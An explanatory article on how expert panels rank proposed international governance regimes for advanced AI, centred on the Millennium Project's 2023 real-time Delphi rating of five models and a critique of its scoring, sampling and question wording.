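# How futures studies rank proposed governance regimes for advanced AI

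## Governance proposals, phases of AI and the criteria for comparing them

A governance regime here means a set of institutions, rules and enforcement powers for controlling how people build and use advanced AI. A ranking orders proposed regimes from better to worse by some standard. The proposals range from a United Nations agency that certifies national licences, through computing centres under international supervision, to development by many contributors with no owner. Most have never been put into practice, so there are no results to compare. To rank them, a panel of experts or a single analyst therefore has to estimate how well each regime would work if governments adopted it.

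Several of these comparisons come from the Millennium Project, a worldwide network of futurists. It began in 1996 after a three-year feasibility study with the United Nations University, according to Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future*. The first stage of its work on AI governance was published as The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023). The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, supported that stage. Its initial list of candidate regimes came from a paper that Jerome Glenn, the Project's chief executive, wrote under contract to the European Commission as input to its strategic planning for 2025–27. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former presidents of the Assembly, later asked Glenn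 to form and chair an expert panel, according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. The panel released its recommendations in May 2025.

The customers for these studies are mostly public bodies and foundations. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) is written for people who make decisions about regulation, advise on it or explain it to the public. They have to consider whether states should found a new body or extend an old one, whether it should be centralised, and whether it needs a formal founding treaty or can start as an informal club of states. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, treat these questions as still open. A ranking might at least shorten the list of options before negotiators spend years on one.

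Most of this work belongs to futures studies, which examines what may lie ahead so that people can act on it now. Its practitioners disagree about how to divide up the field, but a common scheme separates probable, possible and preferable futures. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) turns this scheme into three questions a user might ask: what will happen, what can happen, and how can someone reach a given target? Forecasting answers the first. For example, "Governments will sign a binding AI treaty before 2030" is a forecast that can be checked by 2030. The claim that "a binding treaty would be better than national rules alone" depends on what one wants from governance, such as safety, growth or access for poorer countries, and it can be true even if no government ever signs. It also implies a prediction about what would happen with and without the treaty, which can't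 be tested if governments never sign one.

### Families of proposal

Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new international AI bodies into seven models by what the body would do. They also collected 35 institutions that writers on AI commonly cite as precedents, and 24 more that those writers rarely mention but that Maas and Villalobos thought looked promising. All the proposals in the table come from their review.

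| Model | What the body would do | One proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish what experts agree on, without telling governments how to respond | Global AI Observatory, with an incident database, a registry of crucial AI systems and an annual report |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Give states a forum for agreeing on a response and on informal norms | International AI Organisation, a standard-setting forum in a neutral country |
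| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules | International AI Organization (a separate proposal, despite the name), which would certify countries' oversight and rely on trade barriers against those that fail |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Inspect, license or ban | An authority for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment |
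| Stabilization and emergency response | Warn of incidents and coordinate the response | Geotechnology Stability Board, which would coordinate national regulators and might censor uploads of highly dangerous models |
| International joint research | Pool research between states, in some versions as a monopoly | Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would run the world's only advanced AI facility |
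| Distribution of benefits and access | Bring AI to those who lack it | Frontier AI Collaborative, which would acquire or develop AI systems with pooled funds |

One body can perform several of these functions. MAGIC counts as joint research but makes sense only alongside a moratorium that stops everyone else from building systems that use more than a set amount of computing power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) covers much the same ground with four institutions instead of seven: a scientific commission, a standards organisation, a collaborative for access and a safety research project.

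Ho and colleagues also marked eight functions with a yes, a maybe or a no against four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and managing geopolitical risk. No function got a yes on more than two. Monitoring compliance got a yes for geopolitical risk, a maybe for safety and a no for spreading benefits, while distributing access got a yes for spreading benefits and a maybe for safety and geopolitical risk. Nobody can say which function is better until someone has picked the objective. Neither their paper nor the review of seven models ranks anything, and the review leaves the effectiveness of each model largely to further research.

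A ranking also depends on which proposals it compares. Maas and Villalobos deliberately exclude three other approaches: national rules with effects abroad (such as export controls on chips), applying existing international law, and adapting existing institutions. They warn that recent trends have often pushed states to extend old norms and bodies rather than found new ones. A ranking that contains only new agencies may therefore omit what governments are most likely to do. Their review also dates from 2023, so it doesn't include later proposals. Decentralised development with no owner, one of five models that a Millennium Project panel rated in 2023, fits none of their seven models because it is hardly an institution.

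### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

Which regime looks best depends partly on the kind of AI it has to govern. Much futures work divides AI development into three phases, though researchers dispute the boundaries. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) covers tools with limited purposes, such as diagnosing cancer or driving a car. The Millennium Project also classes generative AI, which answers questions and writes code, as ANI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel and complex problems, with strategies similar to or better than a human's. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), as The Millennium Project defined it in 2023, is AGI that has become independent of people. It would develop its own purposes and pursue them without human understanding, awareness or control. Glenn (2025), in *Future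 of AGI*, still placed the world in the narrow phase.

These definitions affect how each type of AI can be governed. A narrow tool, in this scheme, stays the same until people upgrade it, so an inspector can test it, license it and expect the licence to cover the same system a year later. A system that edits its own code may no longer be the one that passed the test. In its 2023 questions to experts, The Millennium Project assumed that audits of AGI would have to be continuous and asked only how to handle the values behind them. ASI would be harder still to govern, because if it is outside human control by definition, licence conditions cannot constrain it. The Millennium Project concedes that people may be unable to control directly how ASI emerges, and hopes to influence it through rules for the phase before.

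Controls on hardware should work best while only a few organisations can afford to train a powerful model. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that only a government or a very large company can afford today would cost a hundredth as much in four years. A regime that counts chips could therefore work well for the first AGI but badly once there are many.

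### What "better" can mean

In 2023 The Millennium Project published Glenn's list of seven candidate regimes, with a short verdict on each. He wrote that an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the World Trade Organization would be among the easiest to understand, but probably too static to manage AGI. Another candidate was a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, working alongside treaties, but he noted that this approach had not led to a governance system for the climate. He thought the job would probably be split among existing bodies to some extent, but that this would not be enough. A decentralised TransInstitution (the Project's word for a body in which governments, businesses, academics and civil organisations take part) could be the most effective of the seven and the most difficult to establish.

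Each verdict is plausible enough, but no order follows from them. One is about how easily people grasp the idea, another about a track record, another about likelihood. To get an order, a study has to put the same question to every regime. The usual candidates are these, although the names and the borders between them vary:

- Effectiveness: if the regime existed, how far would it achieve its aim?
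- Feasibility: could governments and engineers set it up at all?
- Probability of adoption: how likely are they to do so?
- Desirability: would the results be good, counting side effects such as lost innovation or concentrated power?
- Legitimacy: would the states and people under it accept its authority?
- Enforceability: could it detect violations and make the violators stop?
- Adaptability: could it change its rules as the technology changes?
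- Speed: could it start work, and then act, soon enough to matter?

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear programmes, can rate very differently depending on the criterion. Its main appeal is enforceability, since the version that Sam Altman of OpenAI and others proposed could inspect systems, demand audits and limit deployment. Most of the critics whom Maas and Villalobos summarise object on other grounds. Drexel and Depp doubt its feasibility, because they think states would find such intense oversight prohibitively hard to negotiate even if the inspections worked technically. Sepasspour and Law question its speed. The IAEA dates from 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968 and gained stronger powers of verification only in 1997, forty years after it was founded. Howard would object even to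 an agency that was set up in time, because central control over frontier systems would favour the leading laboratories and anyone willing to steal their models. Stewart does dispute its enforceability, arguing that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems in the way they safeguard nuclear programmes.

The same panel might rank this agency first for enforceability and last for its chance of adoption within five years, without contradicting itself. Asking respondents simply how "effective" a regime would be causes a problem, because each of them then has to decide whether the difficulty of setting it up should lower its rating.

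### How studies collect the judgements

Many of the panel studies descend from the Delphi method. Researchers at RAND, an American defence research organisation, developed it early in the Cold War to forecast how technology would affect warfare. In the classical form it goes like this:

1. The organisers choose a panel of experts and write a questionnaire.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The panellists do not learn who gave which answer, usually not even after the study ends.
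3. A facilitator summarises the answers and the reasons, without names, and sends the summary to everyone.
4. The experts read it and answer again. They can revise their first answers or stand by them.
5. The facilitator repeats the exchange until a stopping rule applies, such as a fixed number of rounds, or answers that have ceased to move.

Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful panellist from dominating the discussion and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. It cannot make up for knowledge the panel lacks, and a badly informed panel that reaches agreement may only have grown more confident in its mistake. The Millennium Project uses a real-time version without rounds, in which the questionnaire stays open for weeks and participants return to revise their answers as they see other people's arguments.

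A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, not a prediction. Analysts write several and ask how well a regime would work in each, such as one in which a country pulls far ahead of the rest.

In multi-criteria scoring, an analyst scores every regime on several criteria like those above, usually weights the criteria, and combines the scores into a total. The analyst then ranks the regimes by total, so changing the weights can change the ranking.

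### Ratings and rankings

Panellists can rate regimes by giving each one a mark, or rank them by placing them in order. Someone who rates can call every option poor or give two of them the same mark. A strict ranking does not allow ties, and it does not show how far apart the regimes are or whether the first is excellent or merely the least bad. Organisers can also sort ratings into a ranking afterwards, as The Millennium Project did.

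Ranking proposals takes arithmetic, but the ratings are often words. In that survey the choices were Very High, High, 50/50, Low and Very Low. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal because the labels have an order but no fixed distance between them. The labels do not show how much more effective a Very High is than a High, or whether that step is as big as the one from Low to Very Low, and two panellists may have quite different steps in mind. Coding the labels as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and taking an average treats the steps as equal, though nobody has measured them.

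The assumption can decide the result. Suppose two panellists give regime A a Very High and a Low, and regime B two Highs. With the usual codes, B wins by an average of 4 to 3.5. But if both panellists consider a Very High twice as good as a High, its code should be 8. With the other codes unchanged, A then wins by 5 to 4, even though neither panellist has changed an answer and both sets of codes keep the ratings in the same order.

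The middle label, "50/50", is ambiguous because it expresses odds, while the other four describe degrees. A panellist might use it to mean "half effective", "as likely to fail as to work" or "no idea", and all three count as a 3 in the average. One participant in the survey wrote, "I give a 50/50 without some very serious foresight work", which seems to mean "no idea".

Organisers can avoid deciding how far apart the labels are by reporting the top-two share, which is the percentage of raters who chose one of the two highest labels. This measure depends only on the order of the labels, but it treats High the same as Very High and 50/50 the same as Very Low. A regime that half the panel rates Very Low can therefore tie with one that nobody rates below 50/50.

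## The Millennium Project's expert rating of five global governance models

In late 2023, the Millennium Project asked a panel to rate how effective each of five governance regimes would be, using a scale of five verbal labels. It is one of the few studies in which a panel judged whole regimes instead of separate rules. The project ranked the regimes by the share of ratings that fell in the top two labels. A TransInstitution assisted by narrow AI tools came first with 51%, and a UN agency with two divisions came last with 41%. Because only ten percentage points separate first from last, fairly small choices about the panel, the questions and the arithmetic can change the order.

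### Where the five models came from

In Phase 1, The Millennium Project drew up 22 questions about how AGI might emerge, which values it should follow, and how to govern and control it. It collected answers from 55 AI experts and thought leaders in the United States, China, the UK, Canada, the EU and Russia. Some were interviewed, some answered in writing, and the views of the rest came from statements already online. Slides from The Millennium Project's *Planning Committee Meeting* (2023) list about 25 as interviewed and another 30 as "documented".

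Later publicity obscured the fact that not all of the material came from interviews. In an August 2026 press release, The Millennium Project (2026) described it as coming from interviews with all 55 experts. SAFN's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a notice from a South Asian foresight network, advertised input from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates. In the Phase 1 report's list of experts, Altman's entry reads "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog".

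Nobody ranked anything in Phase 1. The eighth question asked what options there were for governing the emergence of AGI, and the answers that The Millennium Project printed conflict with each other:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought something like the IAEA would be a start. He expected that governments would eventually have to regulate hardware so that it refuses to run code without a safety certificate.
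- Lambert Hogenhout of the UN Secretariat saw some good in such an agency but thought it would be much harder to set up than the IAEA. Nuclear work needs rare materials, whereas AI methods circulate openly and people can build systems more or less unnoticed.
- Ben Goertzel, who runs SingularityNET, a platform that links many AI programs, thought it "kind of hopeless" to expect governments to keep up. He put more trust in voluntary agreements and in the ethics of the people who build the systems.
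- An anonymous contributor from the Russian Academy of Science expected several regional approaches and no global one.
- An anonymous contributor retired from the OECD considered every existing model inadequate, because a single superintelligence with the wrong goals could be enough to end humanity. This person backed the Project's plan to develop several models and stress-test them against scenarios.

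The Project's choice of models was still changing around the time the survey opened. The Millennium Project slides, from ten days into the survey, show six example models, of which the panel rated four. The other two were an agency like the IAEA or the WTO with enforcement powers, and an online "collective intelligence" system that would govern by publishing information. They may have been dropped because Glenn had already called the first too static and had seen no proof that the second would be enough. In their place, the survey included a multi-agency model, similar to the divided-up regime on Glenn's original list but with a UN agency in charge. The ranking therefore has no result for an IAEA-style inspectorate, although it is among the most discussed proposals and Phase 1 experts had suggested it.

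### How a real-time Delphi works

Theodore Gordon, a co-founder of the Project, published the real-time method with Adam Pease in 2006. The American defence research agency DARPA had paid for work on a faster way to collect expert judgements. In a conventional Delphi everybody has to wait for the slowest panellist and then for the facilitator's summary, once for each round. A real-time Delphi does away with the waiting. The 2023 survey went like this:

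1. The organisers put the questionnaire online on 15 November and sent out an access code. People signed in with an email address and answered a few questions about themselves.
2. Participants chose what to answer. The invitation, The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), asked them to take only the questions they felt comfortable with.
3. For each regime, a participant picked one of the five labels and could add a comment.
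4. Other participants could read the comment without learning who had written it, unless the author chose to sign.
5. Participants could come back as often as they liked, read what others had added, and revise what they had said.
6. The survey closed on 31 December, and the organisers worked with the answers as they then stood.

Software for these surveys usually also shows each participant the group's median and spread, and flags outlying answers. The Project's account of this survey mentions only other people's comments. Seeing a median may draw people towards the middle without giving them a reason to change their ratings, as a good argument would.

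A real-time Delphi also differs from one run in rounds in what participants see before they answer. In a conventional Delphi, the whole panel reads the same summary before answering again. In this real-time survey, a person who answered on 16 November and never returned saw almost nothing from other participants, while a person who arrived on 30 December could read six weeks of comments. Heiko von der Gracht and colleagues have found that the two formats produce comparable results, but their finding is an average over other surveys on other topics. The Millennium Project's report on this survey doesn't give the number of people who returned or changed a rating, so the published counts could consist mostly of first impressions or mostly of revised ratings.

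### Who took part

The Millennium Project wanted a much broader panel than the 55 members of Phase 1, and its nodes (local groups of futurists around the world) did much of the recruiting. It invited AGI experts, international lawyers with some UN experience, ethicists, philosophers, social scientists, futurists and politicians, especially those who would be writing their countries' rules. The participants named in the appendix include Stuart Russell, a former Chilean energy minister, a NASA retiree, two science-fiction authors and employees of Microsoft and Deloitte.

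The Millennium Project reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in to its study and 229 of them answered at least one question. It suggests that the rest just wanted to see the proposals. (It puts their number at 113, though 338 minus 229 is 109.) Between 179 and 190 people rated each regime. On its web page about the study, however, The Millennium Project writes that 335 futurists, diplomats and AGI experts from 65 countries "assessed" the rules and the five regimes. That figure must be an approximate count of sign-ins, and it includes more than a hundred people who assessed nothing.

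The number of countries also varies, apparently for the same reason. The publisher's page for The Millennium Project's 2025 book gives 47 countries instead of 65, and the names in the appendix are also listed with 47 countries. People therefore seem to have signed in from 65 countries, while the named participants were probably based in 47.

Of the panelists who gave their gender, 76% were men. Panelists came from Europe (39%), North America (22%), Latin America (19%), Asia (17%) and Africa (3%). This is a wider spread than in Phase 1, but 3% of a panel this size is only a few people, and a regime meant to bind every country would have to be acceptable in Africa too.

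Recruiting through the nodes also brought in many of the Project's own people. The participants named in the appendix include Glenn, Gordon and at least 18 members of the planning committee printed on the letterhead of The Millennium Project's *AGI Background* (2024), a briefing sheet for policymakers. They may know more about governance than an average recruit, and being named shows only that someone answered at least one question. But Glenn had written before the survey that a TransInstitution could be the most effective model on his list, and a TransInstitution came first. The published data don't show whether the panel independently confirmed his judgement or whether a network of futurists shares its leader's outlook.

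### The models and their ratings

The table gives the full counts from The Millennium Project, in the order in which it ranked the models.

| Model | Very High | High | 50/50 | Low | Very Low | Raters | Published top-two share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransInstitution with narrow AIs | 30 | 60 | 54 | 27 | 8 | 179 | 51% |
| Multi-agency model led by a UN AGI Agency | 25 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 12 | 184 | 47% |
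| Decentralised emergence of AGI | 30 | 54 | 57 | 26 | 20 | 187 | 45% |
| Supervised computing centres | 25 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 180 | 42% |
| UN AI Agency with two divisions | 25 | 53 | 63 | 26 | 23 | 190 | 41% |

**TransInstitution with narrow AIs.** A multi-stakeholder body would work with a system of narrow AIs. Each AI would do particular governance tasks, such as checking that an AGI complies with its licence, and would report continually to the people in the body and to national agencies. One panellist thought something like this would eventually be adopted, but that UN and national leaders would need a lot of education first. Another liked the use of narrow AI but wondered which humans could monitor millions of developments, and compared the task to one person directing all the world's air traffic. A third doubted that a narrow AI could tell when an AGI had violated an ethical principle.

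In the **multi-agency model**, a new UN AGI Agency would lead, and the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme would handle some of the work. Supporters thought countries would trust this more readily than a multi-stakeholder body. Critics mostly complained that it would be bureaucratic and slow. One pointed out that monitoring has proved difficult even for land mines, drugs and chemical weapons, which inspectors can physically examine.

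Under **decentralised emergence**, AGI would arise from the interactions of many organisations and developers, and nobody would own it, "like no one owns the Internet". The example in the question was SingularityNET. One supporter argued that openness makes development visible, so people can devise countermeasures as quickly as others find harmful uses. One opponent wrote that "no ownership means no accountability." Another expected a class system in which each of the many open AGIs would be powerless, while the numerous AGIs backed by governments or corporations would be enormously powerful.

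**Supervised computing centres.** All the most powerful chips for training and running AI would be kept in a limited number of centres under international supervision, and a treaty would give every member country equal rights of access. In its slides, the Millennium Project credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing advocate of strict limits on AI. Panellists objected that countries outside the treaty could carry on, that the centres would be a very attractive target for hackers, and that companies would lose the profits that pay for the research. One panellist thought the plan was pointless because anyone with a good gaming computer can build AI systems. This is true of small systems, but the proposal is about the largest ones.

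The **two-division model** would split a UN AI Agency into one division for narrow AI, including frontier models (the most advanced systems of the day), and another for AGI only. Most critics asked where the boundary lies and expected the divisions to overlap and quarrel over new cases. One thought the distinction would stop mattering once AGI arrived. Another saw neither use nor harm in the split. Many others may have felt the same, since this model got more 50/50 ratings than any other.

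### How the order changes with the arithmetic

The 51% for the TransInstitution is slightly too high. The Project added two rounded percentages, 17 and 34, but 90 of the 179 ratings were favourable, which is 50.3%. The other 89 people chose 50/50 or lower, so the majority was a single rating. The exact share for the multi-agency model is 46.2%, not 47%.

The figures in the next table were calculated for this report from the Project's counts. The means use the usual codes from 5 down to 1. For example, the computing centres received 25 fives, 50 fours, 41 threes, 41 twos and 23 ones, for a total of 553 and a mean of 3.07 across 180 raters.

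| Model | Exact top-two share | Mean score | Very High only | Low or Very Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransInstitution | 50.3% | 3.43 | 16.8% | 19.6% |
| Multi-agency | 46.2% | 3.29 | 13.6% | 24.5% |
| Decentralised | 44.9% | 3.26 | 16.0% | 24.6% |
| Computing centres | 41.7% | 3.07 | 13.9% | 35.6% |
| Two divisions | 41.1% | 3.16 | 13.2% | 25.8% |

By mean score, the computing centres drop from fourth place to last. They have about as many supporters as the two-division agency but more opponents, with 64 people rating them Low or Very Low, against 49 for the agency. The top-two share doesn't reflect this difference, because it is the same whether the other ratings are low or 50/50. Leaving out the ambiguous 50/50 ratings has the same effect as using the mean. Of the remaining ratings, 54% were favourable for the computing centres and 61% for the agency.

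By Very High ratings alone, the decentralised model comes second and the multi-agency model falls to fourth, behind the computing centres. But more people also think the decentralised model would hardly work at all (20 Very Lows against 12). Which of the two ranks second therefore depends on the weight given to a Very High. If a Very High counts for 7 points and the other codes stay the same, the decentralised model moves ahead, by 3.58 to 3.56.

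The TransInstitution ranks first on all of these measures, and it would have the highest mean under any coding that never gives a better label a lower number. It has the largest share of raters at Very High, at High or better, and at 50/50 or better, and the smallest share at Very Low. A model that leads at every cut-off has the highest mean however the labels are spaced. The same test puts the two-division agency below the top three under any such coding. The order of the middle places and which model comes last depend on the coding.

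The TransInstitution led by every measure, but its lead is too small to rule out chance. If the 179 raters were a random sample from a large population of experts, the 95% sampling margin on its share would be about 7 points either way. The gap between first and last, using exact shares, is about 9 points. With two separate samples of this size, the margin on that gap would be about 10 points, so even the largest difference in the ranking would narrowly fail the usual test of statistical significance.

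But largely the same people rated every model, so the proper test compares those who favoured only one model with those who favoured only the other. A simplified example treats the 90 favourable ratings for the TransInstitution and the 78 for the two-division agency as coming from one group of people who rated both. If 70 people favoured both models, then 20 favoured only the TransInstitution and 8 only the agency. If people were equally likely to prefer either model, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 4% of the time. If just 30 favoured both, the split would be 60 to 48, and one at least that lopsided would occur by chance nearly 30% of the time. The published totals fit both cases. Telling them apart would require the individual answers, whereas the Project has published the totals and the comments.

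The bigger problem is that the panel was not a random sample. The Project recruited people through its contacts, and they chose whether to answer and which models to rate. A sampling margin measures only the error from random selection, not how far futurists who accept an invitation from other futurists differ from the diplomats who would have to negotiate a regime. Recruiting more raters in the same way wouldn't reduce that difference.

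### What the panel thought it was rating

Each question asked how effective a regime would be, without defining "effective". The questionnaire had no separate questions on feasibility or the chance of adoption, and the comments in The Millennium Project's report suggest that panellists differed on whether to count them. One objected that the computing centres would limit economic growth, which is a drawback of the regime but doesn't affect whether it would control AGI. Another wrote that the genie was already out of the bottle, and a supporter of the TransInstitution called it a "much more realistic model". Both of these comments are about feasibility.

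This problem affects the decentralised model most. Several panellists remarked that it would happen anyway, and one of them added that "bad actors will act badly" whatever anyone tries. Someone who expects the model to come about could rate it High because it is likely or Low because it would govern nothing. The wording of the question adds to the confusion. It describes how AGI might come into being but names no one who would set or enforce a rule, so "effective" could mean effective at keeping AGI safe or at producing it. The model's third place may partly reflect how likely panellists thought it was.

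The models also overlap. A single UN agency could have two divisions, share its work with the WTO and supervise a set of computing centres. Panellists could therefore rate several models highly without contradicting themselves, but a government that reads the ranking as a choice between five options would be misled. The TransInstitution probably also gained from the wording of its question. Its narrow AIs were to implement the requirements "listed above", meaning the long list of safety rules that the panel had considered in the first six questions. No other model included this list, so panellists who liked the rules had a reason to favour the TransInstitution even if they cared little about how it would be organised.

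The order of the questions may also have influenced the ratings. The report presents the multi-agency model first, followed by the computing centres, the TransInstitution, the two divisions and the decentralised model. One panellist ended a sceptical comment on the TransInstitution by calling it "better than the other two", presumably the two just before it, so at least one person was comparing the models in sequence rather than rating each on its own merits. The report contains no sign that panellists saw the models in different orders, which is the usual way to cancel out such effects.

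The panel also did not rate any model phase by phase. The Millennium Project asked about AGI and told panellists in its invitation to set aside present-day AI. Panellists may have had different kinds of AGI in mind. The report's definition mentions editing code, but the one in the invitation requires only that the system create new strategies for new problems at or beyond human ability. A panellist who had read only the invitation could reasonably imagine a system that does not change after inspection, and licensing looks much more promising for such a system.

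Some ratings may also have been strategic, with participants giving the score that would have the effect they wanted instead of the one they believed. One panellist admitted giving 10 out of 10 to a proposed rule on watching for early signs of superintelligence, mostly because a high score would make informed discussion of it more likely. Nobody admitted doing this with any of the five models, but the temptation was the same, because the invitation stated that the results would be published and that national and UN rule-makers would have to consider items of this kind.

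A few such people could change the order. If eight of the 90 who favoured the TransInstitution had chosen 50/50 instead, it would have lost first place to the multi-agency model. Three such changes would have moved the multi-agency model from second to third, and two would have put the computing centres last. One advantage of the top-two share is that someone who thinks a model deserves a High gains nothing by exaggerating to Very High, whereas every exaggeration changes a mean score.

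### The case for a broad panel

The Millennium Project deliberately recruited many raters who were not experts on AI. Although this invites an obvious objection, the Project argues in its report that building a trusted system of global governance will take politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as people who understand AGI. On its web page, it goes further and predicts that AGI governance will fail if only a small circle of experts and powerful states design it. It presents broad participation as a way to keep power from becoming too concentrated.

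This is a good argument on some of the questions behind the ratings. A diplomat is more likely than a programmer to know whether states would agree to share chips, and a lawyer can judge whether a UN agency could enforce anything against a member state. The argument is weaker where the answer depends on technical facts. A chip designer's view on whether a gaming computer could run an AGI should count for more than a former minister's, but every rating counts equally in the published shares. The organisers invited people by profession and could have met both concerns by reporting each profession's ratings separately. The report contains only the combined totals, so readers can't tell whether the technical experts and the lawyers ranked the models alike.

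The Project also published pages of participants' comments, lightly edited by its staff. A twelfth question asked participants to describe the regime they thought would work, and the Project printed the more than thirty replies at length because it considered them too rich to condense. Some follow the system for civil aviation, in which each country licenses and inspects under international coordination, or the one for medicines, in which a company has to test its product and a regulator can withdraw it later. One panellist wanted a UN body to step in only where states and citizens couldn't regulate themselves. Another thought no global model could work until AGI was a mature technology whose dangers people understood. Nobody rated these suggestions, so they may include a better regime than any of the five.

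The comments are arguably more useful than the percentages, because most of the doubts about what "effective" meant come from reading them. A reader who had only the five shares would have no reason to question the term. The comments would be even more useful if the Project had published each one with its author's rating. Without the ratings, a reader can't tell whether a long, worried comment came from someone who chose High or Very Low.

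### Later uses of the ratings

The Project has not treated the ranking as a recommendation. In a briefing sheet two months after the report came out, it advised readers to use Phase 2 in particular to think the issues through. But the Project also called for a national licensing system for AGI, simulations to test an AGI before it is licensed, and a UN convention with separate sections on narrow AI and AGI. The sheet names none of the five models. The closest match to any of them is the convention's split between narrow AI and AGI, which was the basis of the model ranked last.

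Glenn's 2025 book for The Millennium Project reprints the Delphi questions and their results. It ends by discussing the structure and management of a possible UN AGI agency, which is closer to the second-placed model than to the first. The publisher promotes the book as the latest thinking of 300 AGI experts. That number is roughly the 229 people who answered plus the 55 from Phase 1, so it counts as AGI experts the lawyers, diplomats and novelists whom the Project deliberately invited.

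According to The Millennium Project, the study also led to the UN expert panel under Glenn. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn from the list of 55, along with Lan Xue of China and Mariana Todorova of Bulgaria, who belonged to the Project's AGI team. The introduction to *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (Glenn, 2026) still lists Glenn as the panel's chair. The study therefore affected who advised the UN, but the Project's page does not claim that the five ratings affected the advice.

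In August 2026 the Millennium Project brought the whole study together in *Future AI*, a 169-page report. According to the report's page, Phase 2 is the same survey of "335 people from 65 countries" with the same five models, and the new material is Phase 3, a set of five scenarios running to 2035. None of the Project's accounts of the study up to that month mentions a second rating. The Project now runs online conversations with Polis, a tool in which people agree or disagree with short statements, but this is a different exercise whose results can't be compared with the 2023 percentages.

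All the ratings therefore date from a few weeks at the end of 2023. In 2025 Glenn still thought the world was in the narrow AI phase. By July 2026, in an interview summarised in The Millennium Project's *Global AGI governance and the synthetic society* (2026), he saw signs that superintelligence was already emerging and thought the time left to act might be short. Nobody has asked the panel whether it would now rate the models differently.

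## Expert panels that rate separate rules and policies

Most expert panels on AI governance rate separate rules, such as licensing, outside audits, liability for harm or "red lines" (bans on particular uses). Few rate whole regimes. The panel in the Millennium Project's 2023 survey did both, rating 41 separate requirements and then the five governance models.

Panels rate separate rules rather than whole regimes for practical reasons. An organiser can state a rule in one sentence and be fairly sure that all the panellists understand it the same way, whereas a description of a regime takes a paragraph and may still leave open who appoints the inspectors. Many rules also exist somewhere already, so panellists have some experience to go on. Officials can use the results more easily too, because they can more often add a rule to a bill than choose a regime. There are also far too many possible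 regimes to rate, since ten rules that a government can either adopt or leave out make 1,024 different packages.

But rules affect one another, so the best-rated ones may not form the best package. Suppose companies would release 100 dangerous systems without any rules. Outside audits alone would stop 40, the companies' own tests alone would stop 35, and liability alone would deter 20. A panel with perfect knowledge would rank the rules in that order, and a government that could adopt only two would choose audits and tests. But if the audits catch everything the tests catch, this pair would stop only 40. Audits and liability would stop 60 if liability deters only releases that an audit would have passed.

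Some rules are also useless alone. A licensing law and inspectors to enforce it may each stop nothing without the other. A panel that rates them separately could put both last, even if the two together would work better than anything else on its list.

### An early survey that approved everything

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies that try to build AGI should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Fifty-one replied, rating 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every practice had a positive average, and the lowest was 0.4, for notifying other labs. Seven practices, including outside audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities, each had the support of 98% of the people who rated them.

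Respondents to this survey didn't have to estimate what a practice would cost or choose between practices, so the results are of little use to a regulator who can impose only five of the 50. The results also don't show support for the whole list. The average practice had 85% support, so the average respondent withheld support from about seven of the 50. If those seven differed from person to person, there may have been nobody on the panel who wanted all 50.

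Staff of AI companies agreed with the practices more strongly than academics did, with an average score of 1.54 against 1.16. This may be partly because Schuett and colleagues took many of the practices from what the companies already did or planned to do.

### A policy Delphi on European AI rules

The policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff described in 1970, is a variant of the Delphi method for questions without a single right answer. Its organisers want to see the full range of options and why people disagree about them, so they recruit a mixed panel and don't seek consensus. They also ask about desirability, feasibility and importance separately, so a panellist can rate a treaty as highly desirable but infeasible. The Millennium Project's single question on effectiveness didn't allow this.

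Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used this method to study the future of AI governance in Europe. They work at Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, and the University of Turku, and as far as they know theirs is the first policy Delphi on the governance of AI itself. It went like this:

1. They tried out their questions at a roundtable in Brussels in October 2023.
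2. In April 2024 they invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry, the European Commission and the European Parliament. The first questionnaire had 18 items, and 22 people answered it.
3. They analysed the scores and comments and wrote a shorter second questionnaire about more concrete policies.
4. They sent it to the same contact list at the end of May. Nineteen people answered, of whom twelve had also taken part in the first round.

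In all, 29 people took part, one in seven of those invited. Nearly all were academics, EU policymakers or people from think tanks. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the panel's confidence in formal regulation.

The researchers also departed from the usual Delphi procedure. The second questionnaire mentioned only general findings from the first round, and participants could not revise their earlier answers. They chose this approach because the first round had produced a great deal of text, the second covered different questions, and the seven newcomers had no earlier answers to revise. The study therefore works more like two linked surveys than like a Delphi in which people respond to each other's arguments, and its percentages reflect participants' first opinions.

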